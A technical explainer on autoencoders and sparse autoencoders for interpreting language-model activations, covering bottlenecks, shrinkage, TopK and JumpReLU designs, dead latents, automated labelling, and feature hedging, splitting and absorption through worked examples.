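The limit does not make the text readable, and nothing in the loss requires the description to mean what it appears to mean. When both models started as plain copies of the model under study, training was unstable and the descriptions were nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, and added a penalty during reinforcement learning that helped keep the descriptions readable. The resulting descriptions often get the theme right but the specifics wrong, for example by naming a king who belongs to the dynasty the text discusses but whom the text never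 mentions.

Sparse autoencoders have a form of the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training does not make the latents interpretable, so a person or a model has to label them afterwards. A capacity limit prevents the autoencoder from simply copying its input, but many different codes can satisfy that limit.

### What happens without a bottleneck

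Non-linear autoencoders are less likely to copy their inputs than the linear calculation suggests. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) tests this on anomaly detection. The autoencoder trains on normal inputs only, and a large reconstruction error marks a new input as an anomaly. An autoencoder that copied exactly would have zero error on every input, so it could not detect anomalies. The standard score, AUROC, is the probability that a random anomaly has a larger error than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

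Yong and Brintrup removed the bottleneck by widening the code and by adding skip connections, which carry information from the encoder's layers to the decoder's without passing through the code. In one test, they trained on CIFAR photographs and treated pictures of house numbers, from the SVHN dataset, as anomalies. In another, they trained on pictures of clothing and treated handwritten digits as anomalies. The first three rows below are for an ensemble, which averages the results of ten networks.

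| Test | Narrow | Wide | Narrow with skips | Wide with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR against SVHN | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Clothing against digits | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.920 | 0.928 |
| Eight tabular datasets | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.886 | 0.860 |
| Average over all models and tests | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.866 | 0.867 |

Nearly all of the large gain on CIFAR, the paper's main result, comes from the skip connections. (The abstract gives the best score as 0.857, but the highest in the paper's table is 0.849.) Width alone adds 0.003 on CIFAR and 0.010 on average, about the size of the standard error. Skip connections also made the ensemble worse on clothing. They are of little use for decomposing activations, because they let the decoder rebuild the input from information missing from the code.

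Widening the code could hardly have made a difference on CIFAR, because the narrowest layer had 100 units in both the "narrow" and the "wide" versions. The encoder that Yong and Brintrup list for images has a 100-unit layer just before the code, and the decoder mirrors it. Even the smallest code they tried was wider than that, with about 307 units, a tenth of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image.

The tabular datasets are a fairer test of width, because there the layers before the code were four times as wide as the input. Of the five kinds of autoencoder tested, three did better with a wide code and two did worse, all by less than 0.03 AUROC. All of them scored above 0.8, so none had learned to copy its input exactly. They may still have come close, since AUROC depends only on the order of the errors. An autoencoder with errors of 0.001 on normal inputs and 0.002 on anomalies would score a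 perfect 1.

Yong and Brintrup suggest that the non-linear layers, training in small batches, the optimizer and a mild penalty on the weights make copying harder to learn. They also point to memorization. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with layers of 512 units on 100 points in three dimensions, then repeatedly fed its output back in as input. Most starting points ended up at one of the training points, whereas an exact copier would have left them where they were. Such a network would have large errors on anomalies because it pulls them towards normal examples. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved that a network can pull points towards the training examples while its average error is arbitrarily close to zero.

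Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue for very narrow codes. In their theory, the code should carry everything needed to describe a healthy image and nothing about a lesion, so its information content should match that of healthy images. Reducing the code from 128 latents to 4 raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.729 on one set of chest X-rays and from 0.486 to 0.613 on another. Brain scans, which vary more between healthy people, needed 32 latents in one dataset and 16 in another. With a single latent, the AUROC on the first brain dataset fell to 0.366, worse than chance. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the best sizes using the test results, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

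The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cai and colleagues got their gains by reducing the code from 128 latents to a handful, and Yong and Brintrup never tried codes that narrow on images. Cai and colleagues also saw no exact copying in their widest codes, where errors were still lowest on the training images and highest on the diseased ones. Both results fit the view that copying is not the usual failure in non-linear autoencoders. A code can be too wide for anomaly detection long before the autoencoder copies everything, because it may already have enough capacity to represent the anomalies.

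A narrow code also does not ensure that only normal inputs have a low error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders perfectly reconstruct some points arbitrarily far from the data. If the training data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), one latent is enough to reconstruct them, but it reconstructs (1000, 1000) just as well. Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in small non-linear networks with a single latent. The code's width limits the number of dimensions in which the error is low, but not how far that region extends. Sparsity has the same weakness, since a point far along one dictionary direction needs only one active latent.

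### Which limit each kind of autoencoder relies on

The width of the code is the only explicit limit in a plain undercomplete autoencoder. With d latents or more, a linear version will copy its input, and only the side effects of training can keep a non-linear version from doing the same. Those side effects may be enough for anomaly detection, where anomalies only need larger reconstruction errors than normal inputs. Yong and Brintrup say that their results imply nothing about other uses. Finding features is much more demanding than anomaly detection, because the individual latents have to mean something.

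A sparse autoencoder constrains the code to be sparse rather than narrow, usually through an L1 penalty or a TopK rule. Without the sparsity constraint, a wide dictionary could copy the activations.

Sparsity also makes the latents less arbitrary. The matrix G from the earlier example leaves every reconstruction unchanged, but it turns the code (2, 0), which has one active latent, into (4, 2), which has two. A loss with a sparsity penalty is therefore lower for (2, 0).

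## How an overcomplete sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with one layer of encoder weights, a ReLU and one layer of decoder weights. Most later designs keep this layout and change only the activation function or the loss.

### From an activation to a code and back

The main dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* has 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. An activation x from that layer is a list of 512 numbers, which the autoencoder processes in four steps.

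1. It subtracts a fixed offset b, so that it only has to account for how this activation differs from a typical one.
2. It multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W₁, which has 4,096 rows, and adds a bias e. This gives one number per latent, which is large if x − b points in roughly the same direction as that latent's row.
3. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. In a trained autoencoder nearly all of them are negative, so the code z is mostly zeros.
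4. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent by its direction, adds up the results and adds b back.

In symbols, the first three steps are

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + e)

and the fourth is the decoder's weighted sum, as before. If 40 latents are active, the sum has 40 terms and the other 4,056 directions play no part. Those 40 latents, with their values, are the decomposition of x.

Each latent has an encoder row, used to detect a feature, and a decoder direction, used to write that feature into the reconstruction. These two vectors can point in different directions. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) with similar decoder directions. The latents' encoder rows were less similar, which helps keep each latent from responding to the others' inputs. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that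 the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and decoder direction was only 0.5 in his replication, an angle of 60 degrees.

Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the L1 penalty. Since the ReLU leaves no negative latents, this is simply their sum. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction.

Training could lower this penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions to match, as with the sparsity penalty of Ranzato and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every direction at length 1. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, does this by rescaling the directions after every training step. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method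 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each latent by the length of its direction inside the penalty, so that shrinking a latent and lengthening its direction to match no longer lowers the penalty.

### Three vectors in a plane

The smallest useful example has inputs in two dimensions. Suppose every input is one of three unit vectors, spaced 120 degrees apart and equally likely:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

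Their average is zero, and they have a variance of 0.5 along each axis, for a total of 1.

| Autoencoder | Codes for v₁, v₂ and v₃ | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| One linear latent | 1; −0.5; −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two linear latents | (1, 0); (−0.5, 0.87); (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 |
| Three non-negative latents | (1, 0, 0); (0, 1, 0); (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

With one linear latent along the first axis, v₂ and v₃ get the same code, so the decoder gives them the same reconstruction. Any other line through the centre also leaves half the variance unexplained, because the variance is the same in every direction.

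Two linear latents reconstruct all three vectors perfectly, but the code is only the pair of coordinates we started with. Any rotation of the axes reconstructs them equally well, and neither latent represents one of the three vectors.

With three latents, the encoder rows and the decoder directions can both be v₁, v₂ and v₃, with no biases. For the input v₁, the encoder computes (1, −0.5, −0.5), the ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns v₁. The other two vectors work the same way. The reconstruction is no better than with two latents, but each vector now has its own latent.

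Leaving b at zero is harmless here because zero is the centre of the three vectors. If the directions have length 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, the latents must add up to at least the distance between b and the input. Its average over the three vectors is smallest when b is at their centre. The point that minimises this average distance is called the geometric median, and Bricken and colleagues start b at the geometric median of their activations.

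### Many codes for the same input

The third latent also creates a problem that the two-latent code did not have. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three latents changes nothing in the reconstruction:

(1 + t)v₁ + tv₂ + tv₃ = v₁ + t(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) = v₁

The code (1 + t, t, t) therefore reconstructs v₁ perfectly for every t ≥ 0. For example, (3, 2, 2) is as accurate as (1, 0, 0), although it makes v₁ look like a mixture of all three vectors. The L1 penalty distinguishes these codes because it grows with the sum of the latents, 1 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0.

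With any overcomplete dictionary, an input has infinitely many codes that give the same reconstruction, even when the directions are correct. For example, with 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, there are at least 3,584 independent ways to change the code without changing the reconstruction. This ambiguity differs from the one in PCA-like autoencoders, where the directions are arbitrary but each input has only one code once they are fixed.

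Sparsity can make the code unique again. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) gives a condition based on the smallest linearly dependent set of dictionary directions. A set is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of its directions is zero although the weights are not all zero. If a code has fewer active latents than half the size of that smallest set, every other code that gives the same reconstruction has more active latents.

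To prove this, suppose two different codes, with k and k′ active latents, give the same reconstruction. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of the directions that equals zero. At most k + k′ of the weights are non-zero, so k + k′ must be at least s, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If k is below s/2, then k′ must be above s/2, so the other code is less sparse.

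In the example, no two directions are parallel, but all three are linearly dependent, so s is 3. A code with one active latent is below the limit of 1.5, so it is the sparsest. A code with two active latents is above the limit and may not be the sparsest. Because v₁ + v₂ equals −v₃, the code (1, 1, 0) gives the same reconstruction as the sparser code (0, 0, −1). A ReLU rules out the negative code, but the general condition does not depend on signs.

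For random directions in 512 dimensions, s is 513, so codes with up to 256 active latents are unique. That limit is well above an L0 of 40, but the directions in a trained dictionary are not random, and s can be much smaller. Three latents whose directions lie in one plane bring s down to 3, and two parallel latents bring it down to 2, where the condition no longer guarantees uniqueness for any code with active latents. Near-duplicates like the base64 latents cause almost as much ambiguity, because the reconstruction is only approximate. The condition therefore shows that sparse codes can be unique, but it doesn't guarantee that a real autoencoder's codes are. It also assumes the dictionary is given, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn one.

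Finding the sparsest code by trying every set of 32 latents out of 4,096 would mean checking about 10⁸⁰ sets. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews conditions under which efficient methods are guaranteed to find it. One such method is minimizing the L1 penalty. If the directions have length 1 and the input lies exactly along one of them, this method always finds the sparsest code, because no combination of other directions can reach the input with a smaller L1 penalty.

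When more latents are active, the L1 penalty can fail to select the correct code, because it measures the total strength of the latents and not their number. Suppose a three-dimensional input is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and the dictionary also contains three directions spaced evenly around the input, each 10 degrees away from it. The correct code uses two latents and has an L1 penalty of 2. The other three latents can produce the same input with a penalty of 1.44, so the L1 penalty favours the less sparse code.

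### How the L1 penalty shrinks latents

The L1 penalty also distorts codes that use the right latents. Suppose the input is v₁ and the code is (c, 0, 0). The loss is then

(1 − c)² + λc

and its derivative, −2(1 − c) + λ, is zero at

c = 1 − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at c = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 for perfect reconstruction. The autoencoder activates the correct latent but underestimates its strength by 10%. An encoder bias of −0.1 on each latent is enough to produce this error.

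If the input is v₁ with strength s, the best code value is s − λ/2, which here is s − 0.1. This fixed loss matters most for weak inputs. An input of strength 0.2 is coded as 0.1, and one of strength 0.1 or less is coded as 0.

Shrinkage appeared in sparse coding long before language models. In *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, Olshausen (1996) explains that the codes that fit an image perfectly form a ridge, much like the line (1 + t, t, t). With a sparsity penalty, the best code lies slightly off the ridge, towards zero.

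In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether an L1 penalty makes latent values too small in autoencoders trained on language model activations. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were larger on average than the original ones in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in autoencoders without the penalty.

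Correcting the values afterwards does not remove all the error, because the directions were also trained under the penalty. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to using the same encoder to decide which latents are active and to estimate how strong they are. Deciding which latents are active requires a sparsity penalty, but the penalty only introduces error into the estimates of their strength. The paper's gated autoencoder computes the two separately and applies the L1 penalty only when deciding which latents are active. It removed the shrinkage and, at typical settings, needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

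### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Three simpler designs avoid shrinkage by leaving the size of an active latent out of the sparsity constraint.

| Design | Encoder outputs that survive | Sparsity term in the loss | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive ones | λ × sum of the latents | Varies |
| TopK | The k largest for each token | None | k |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest among n tokens | None | Varies, k on average |
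| JumpReLU | Those above the latent's own threshold | λ × number of active latents | Varies |

With k = 1, TopK changes the encoder output (1, −0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0, 0). The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the 1 to 0.9. Gao and colleagues took the rule from Makhzani and Frey. TopK lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of trying many values of λ, and it reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders with the same L0.

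A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however much or little there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which relaxes the limit by applying it to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each one. Suppose that k is 2 and that the encoder outputs are (5, 4, 3, 0.2) for one token and (2, 0.5, 0.1, 0) for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers in the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

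A token's code now depends on which other tokens are in its batch, which would be awkward when analysing a text, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. The threshold is the smallest output kept in each batch, averaged across batches. In their experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information, was typical of the tokens that used very few.

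JumpReLU uses a separate threshold for each latent from the start. In the earlier example of five features in a plane, an ordinary ReLU can remove the false readings of 0.31 only if at least 0.31 is subtracted from every reading, which reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69 or less. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 sets the false readings to zero and leaves the true reading unchanged.

The penalty is λ for each active latent, whatever the size of its activation. In the three-vector example, the loss for v₁ becomes (1 − c)² + λ if the latent is on and 1 if it is off. The best value is therefore c = 1 when λ is below 1, and no value of λ makes the best c fall between 0 and 1.

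The thresholds are hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold doesn't affect the loss on an input unless the encoder output is right at the threshold, so the gradient for a single input is zero almost everywhere. The average loss over all inputs does change, because a few of them are always near the threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate that change from the inputs in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if keeping the latent on for these inputs reduces the squared error by less than λ, and lowers it if the reduction is greater than λ.

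The differences in accuracy between the newer designs are small. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, however, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the sparsest of the three settings.

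The choice of design may matter more for which latents the autoencoder learns. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can only isolate a concept that such a boundary separates from everything else. In TopK the latents compete, so the region where one is active can have a more complicated shape, but fixing k means assuming that all concepts need the same number of latents. Two autoencoders with the same L0 and FVU could therefore pick out different concepts.

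### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it never becomes active. With a ReLU, a dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training on that error can't reactivate it. The same is true of a latent that is never among the top k. In practice, researchers call a latent dead if it has been inactive for a large number of tokens, often 10 million.

Dead latents waste much of a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead by the end of training. The largest had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it.

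Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling, at four points during training, those that had not been active for 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew a random input, favouring inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and pointed the latent's decoder direction and encoder row at that input. They set the new encoder row to a fifth of the average length so that the latent would start out weakly active and disturb the others as little as possible, but the loss still jumped after each round.

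Gao and colleagues use a gentler method, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the working latents. At each step, they use the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder outputs. They multiply the squared error of this second reconstruction by a small factor, such as 1/32, and add it to the loss. This gives the dead latents a gradient towards representing what the dictionary still misses, and adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also initialize each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

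A latent can also be nearly dead. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and the researchers think they are a by-product of training with no counterpart in the language model. Counting all the latents that are not dead can therefore overstate the useful size of a dictionary.

### Why so many directions, and why such a simple encoder

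Bricken and colleagues thought the layer was in superposition, so they wanted more directions than neurons and expected the codes to be sparse. If the layer instead had only 300 features, fewer than its neurons, the extra latents would still be used, because they can always reduce the loss a little further.

The choice of encoder is less obvious, since much stronger methods exist. When Olshausen and Field learned patterns from images in 1996, they minimized the squared error plus a penalty on the patterns' weights, which is the sparse autoencoder's loss in different notation. But they had no encoder, so an inner loop searched for the best weights for each image, and then an outer loop adjusted the patterns. They also had to keep the patterns at a fixed size, for the same reason that sparse autoencoders do, and Olshausen called this step rather ad hoc.

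A sparse autoencoder replaces the inner search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is much faster but less accurate. In the three-vector example, take the input v₁ + v₂. With a very small λ, a search over non-negative codes finds (1, 1, 0). The encoder computes (0.5, 0.5, −1), so its code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. No choice of weights would let this kind of encoder give the correct codes for all three vectors and all three of their pairwise sums.

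Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods but preferred the simple encoder for two reasons. First, an autoencoder can easily handle the 8 billion activations they trained on, a number they thought necessary to cover the features of a model trained on varied text. Second, a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, and the language model is certainly not doing that. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is very similar to an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition.

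The second argument is reasonable but loose. A deep model can process an activation over many layers, so it may be able to separate features that a single step cannot. And even if an MLP layer could read a feature, the model may not use it. The researchers call the sparse autoencoder a "weak dictionary learning algorithm", and the scaling argument alone would probably have justified using it.

Gao and colleagues date overcomplete dictionaries to 1993, autoencoders with sparsity penalties to the 2000s, and the first applications to language models to 2021 and 2022. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat sparse autoencoders as a direct continuation of sparse coding.

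### Training on large models

Most of the work in training a sparse autoencoder on a large model is handling the data. Researchers run billions of tokens of text through the language model and collect its activations at the chosen layer. They shuffle the activations so that a batch isn't made up of neighbouring tokens from one document, and rescale each layer's activations by a single constant so that a given λ has roughly the same effect at every layer. They also commonly start λ at zero and increase it gradually.

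To cover a whole family of models in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is slightly over a million gigabytes) and used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3.

The method has changed little since then. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They also use JumpReLU, and for the two smaller models they train autoencoders on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of every layer. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. They trained on about 9 billion tokens of educational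 web pages using 14 Nvidia GPUs, so a project of this kind no longer requires a leading laboratory.

BatchTopK is also in current use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies latents that stay active over several tokens, uses BatchTopK to train every autoencoder and replaces it with a fixed threshold afterwards. It then differs little from JumpReLU, since both compare each encoder output with a threshold, but BatchTopK uses the same threshold for all latents instead of a separate one for each.

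### Labelling the latents

With thousands or millions of latents, people can label only a small sample by hand, so language models do most of the labelling.

Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 short passages for each latent, with the latent's value marked on each token. Some were passages where the latent was strongest, some came from weaker levels, and some were random. Others contained the tokens that most activated the latent, but in different contexts, to help Claude notice when the context mattered. Claude wrote a short explanation, then used only that explanation in a new conversation to predict the latent's values on about sixty new passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

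Templeton and colleagues also checked selected latents more directly. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each latent's label fit passages that activate the latent, from 0 if the label was irrelevant to the passage to 3 if it clearly described the highlighted text.

Both methods can give high scores to labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" would score well on passages where the latent is active, although it would be wrong about most other uses of the word. The rating from 0 to 3 is more prone to this problem because it uses only passages where the latent is active. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific.

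A latent can also score highly without reflecting much of what the model has learned. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with randomized weights, its latents had a higher median score than those from the trained model. Many of the randomized model's latents responded to a single token, a pattern that is very easy to describe and predict.

Researchers interested in one behaviour can skip general labels and search for latents related to it. He et al. looked for latents connected with refusing a request. They wrote an exchange in which a user asks for help with hacking and the assistant declines, ran it through the model, and kept only the activations on the assistant's reply. They ranked the latents by how often and how strongly they were active there, then tested the top candidates by changing their values and checking whether the model refused more often.

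## How the number of latents changes what is learned

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its width, the number of latents. A sparsity constraint works at any width, so researchers can compare autoencoders with 128 latents and with 100,000 trained on the same activations. More latents generally improve reconstruction, but the latents themselves do not steadily get better. Narrow autoencoders tend to mix features together, while wide ones tend to split general features into pieces.

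### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

If two features often occur together and only one latent is available for them, that latent represents a mixture of the two. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this problem and traced it to the reconstruction error.

Their simplest case has two features and one latent. The features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and f₂ is never active without f₁, as "poodle" would never be active without "dog". The input is f₁ with probability 0.3, f₁ + f₂ with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. The encoder and decoder share a single direction v of length 1 and have no biases.

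Ideally v would be f₁. The autoencoder would then miss f₂ whenever it occurred, for an average squared error of 0.1. To see whether another direction does better, note that the reconstruction of x is (v·x)v, which leaves an error of ‖x‖² − (v·x)². The average error is therefore

0.5 − vᵀMv

Here 0.5 is the average squared length of the inputs, and M is the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The diagonal entries of M are the fractions of inputs on which each feature is active, and each of the other two entries is the fraction on which both features are active.

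The best v is M's top eigenvector, 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, which is about 17 degrees from f₁. This mixed latent loses 8% of the squared length of f₁ when f₁ occurs alone, but it reduces the error on f₁ + f₂ from 1 to 0.45, so the average error falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

PCA gives the same answer if the average input isn't subtracted first. The ReLU makes no difference because v·x is never negative here. So without a sparsity penalty, a sparse autoencoder with one latent is an undercomplete linear autoencoder.

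An L1 penalty barely changed the best direction when Chanin and colleagues tried λ = 0.1. Because f₂ only occurs when the latent is already active, mixing it in does not make the latent active more often. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the features usually occur together, the best direction is 40 degrees from f₁ and the latent is almost an equal mixture of the two.

A single latent can also mix features that don't form a strict hierarchy. If f₂ can occur alone but is more likely when f₁ is present, the latent mixes them, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this. If f₂ is less likely when f₁ is present, the latent includes a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty does not help. In both cases, an autoencoder with two latents recovered both features perfectly, so the lack of a second latent caused the mixing.

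### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained a dictionary, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. The hedging degree is the average distance that the old latents' decoder directions move within the space spanned by the new ones. The same average for 64 random directions is subtracted as a baseline.

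In one test, a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to stylesheets linked in HTML. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, so this overlap is expected.

They then measured hedging in dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Hedging was much worse in the narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero. Only the dictionaries with fewer than 2,304 latents are undercomplete. A dictionary with 4,096 latents is already 1.8 times overcomplete, and one with 65,536 is 28 times overcomplete. Having more latents than dimensions therefore does not eliminate hedging, which depends on whether correlated features have their own latents.

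The measure may exaggerate the effect of width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 latents by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the larger dictionary, most of the old latents are probably only weakly related to the new ones, and including them lowers the average.

### Feature splitting in wide dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons, and found that one latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several in a larger one. They call this feature splitting. For example, the dictionary with 512 latents has one for base64 text, the one with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Of the three, one responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text.

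Some latents in a larger dictionary combine parts of several latents from a smaller one, so latents do not always split neatly like the branches of a tree. One of the larger dictionaries also has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

One explanation is that the sparsity penalty favours specific latents whether or not the model has matching features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, so a blue square activates two latents. With nine latents, the dictionary can represent every combination, so a blue square needs only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, this reduces the L1 penalty for a blue square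 from 2 to 1.41, even though colour and shape are independent.

Bricken and colleagues suspect that the language model also represents some combinations itself. Suppose it had separate features for "the" and for physics. Their effects on the next token would add up, so the model would give more probability both to words that follow "the" and to words that occur in physics. A single feature for "the" in physics text can predict physics nouns more sharply. The latents' predictions do differ by topic. One for "the" in mathematical text favours words like "denominator", while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier".

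It is unclear whether splitting ever stops. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. However, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) finds that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder keep refining as they widen until they are little more than a list of the data, with a separate latent for every ray. A ray is a set of activations that point in the same direction and differ only in size.

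*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment in which splitting stopped. The experiment used a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be, and dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew. With 0.01 it kept rising, and with 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. A moderate penalty can therefore stop splitting over a practical range of widths. However, the researchers could tell that 0.01 was too weak because they knew the task limited the number of features, and no such limit is known for a language model.

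### Feature absorption

Some splits do little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Both are easy to identify, and together they cover the general feature. The paper is mainly about feature absorption, a less visible problem in which a general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs where it should.

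One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It is not active on the token "short", but a latent for the word "short" is. Researchers compared both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction in activation space from labelled examples. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as strongly active, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

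The language model used this information. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent did. After the probe direction was removed from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect.

We can see the cause by adding a second latent to the earlier example with f₁ and f₂. The "sum of latents" below is the L1 penalty before multiplying by λ.

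| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Code for f₁ | Code for f₁ + f₂ | Average squared error | Average sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, unmixed | f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| One latent, hedging | 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Two latents, faithful | f₁ and f₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two latents, absorbing | f₁ and 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 0.44 |

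Both two-latent dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity cost, which is lower for the absorbing one. The absorbing dictionary also has fewer active latents on average, 0.4 compared with 0.5 for the faithful one. A simple encoder can produce the absorbing code. If the first latent's encoder row is f₁ − f₂, the latent outputs 1 on f₁ and 0 on f₁ + f₂. It looks like a detector for f₁ but is inactive whenever f₂ is present.

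The absorbing dictionary only works because f₂ never occurs alone. To reconstruct f₂ by itself, it would have to subtract f₁, and the ReLU does not allow negative latents. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on four independent artificial features, it recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared only between those two.

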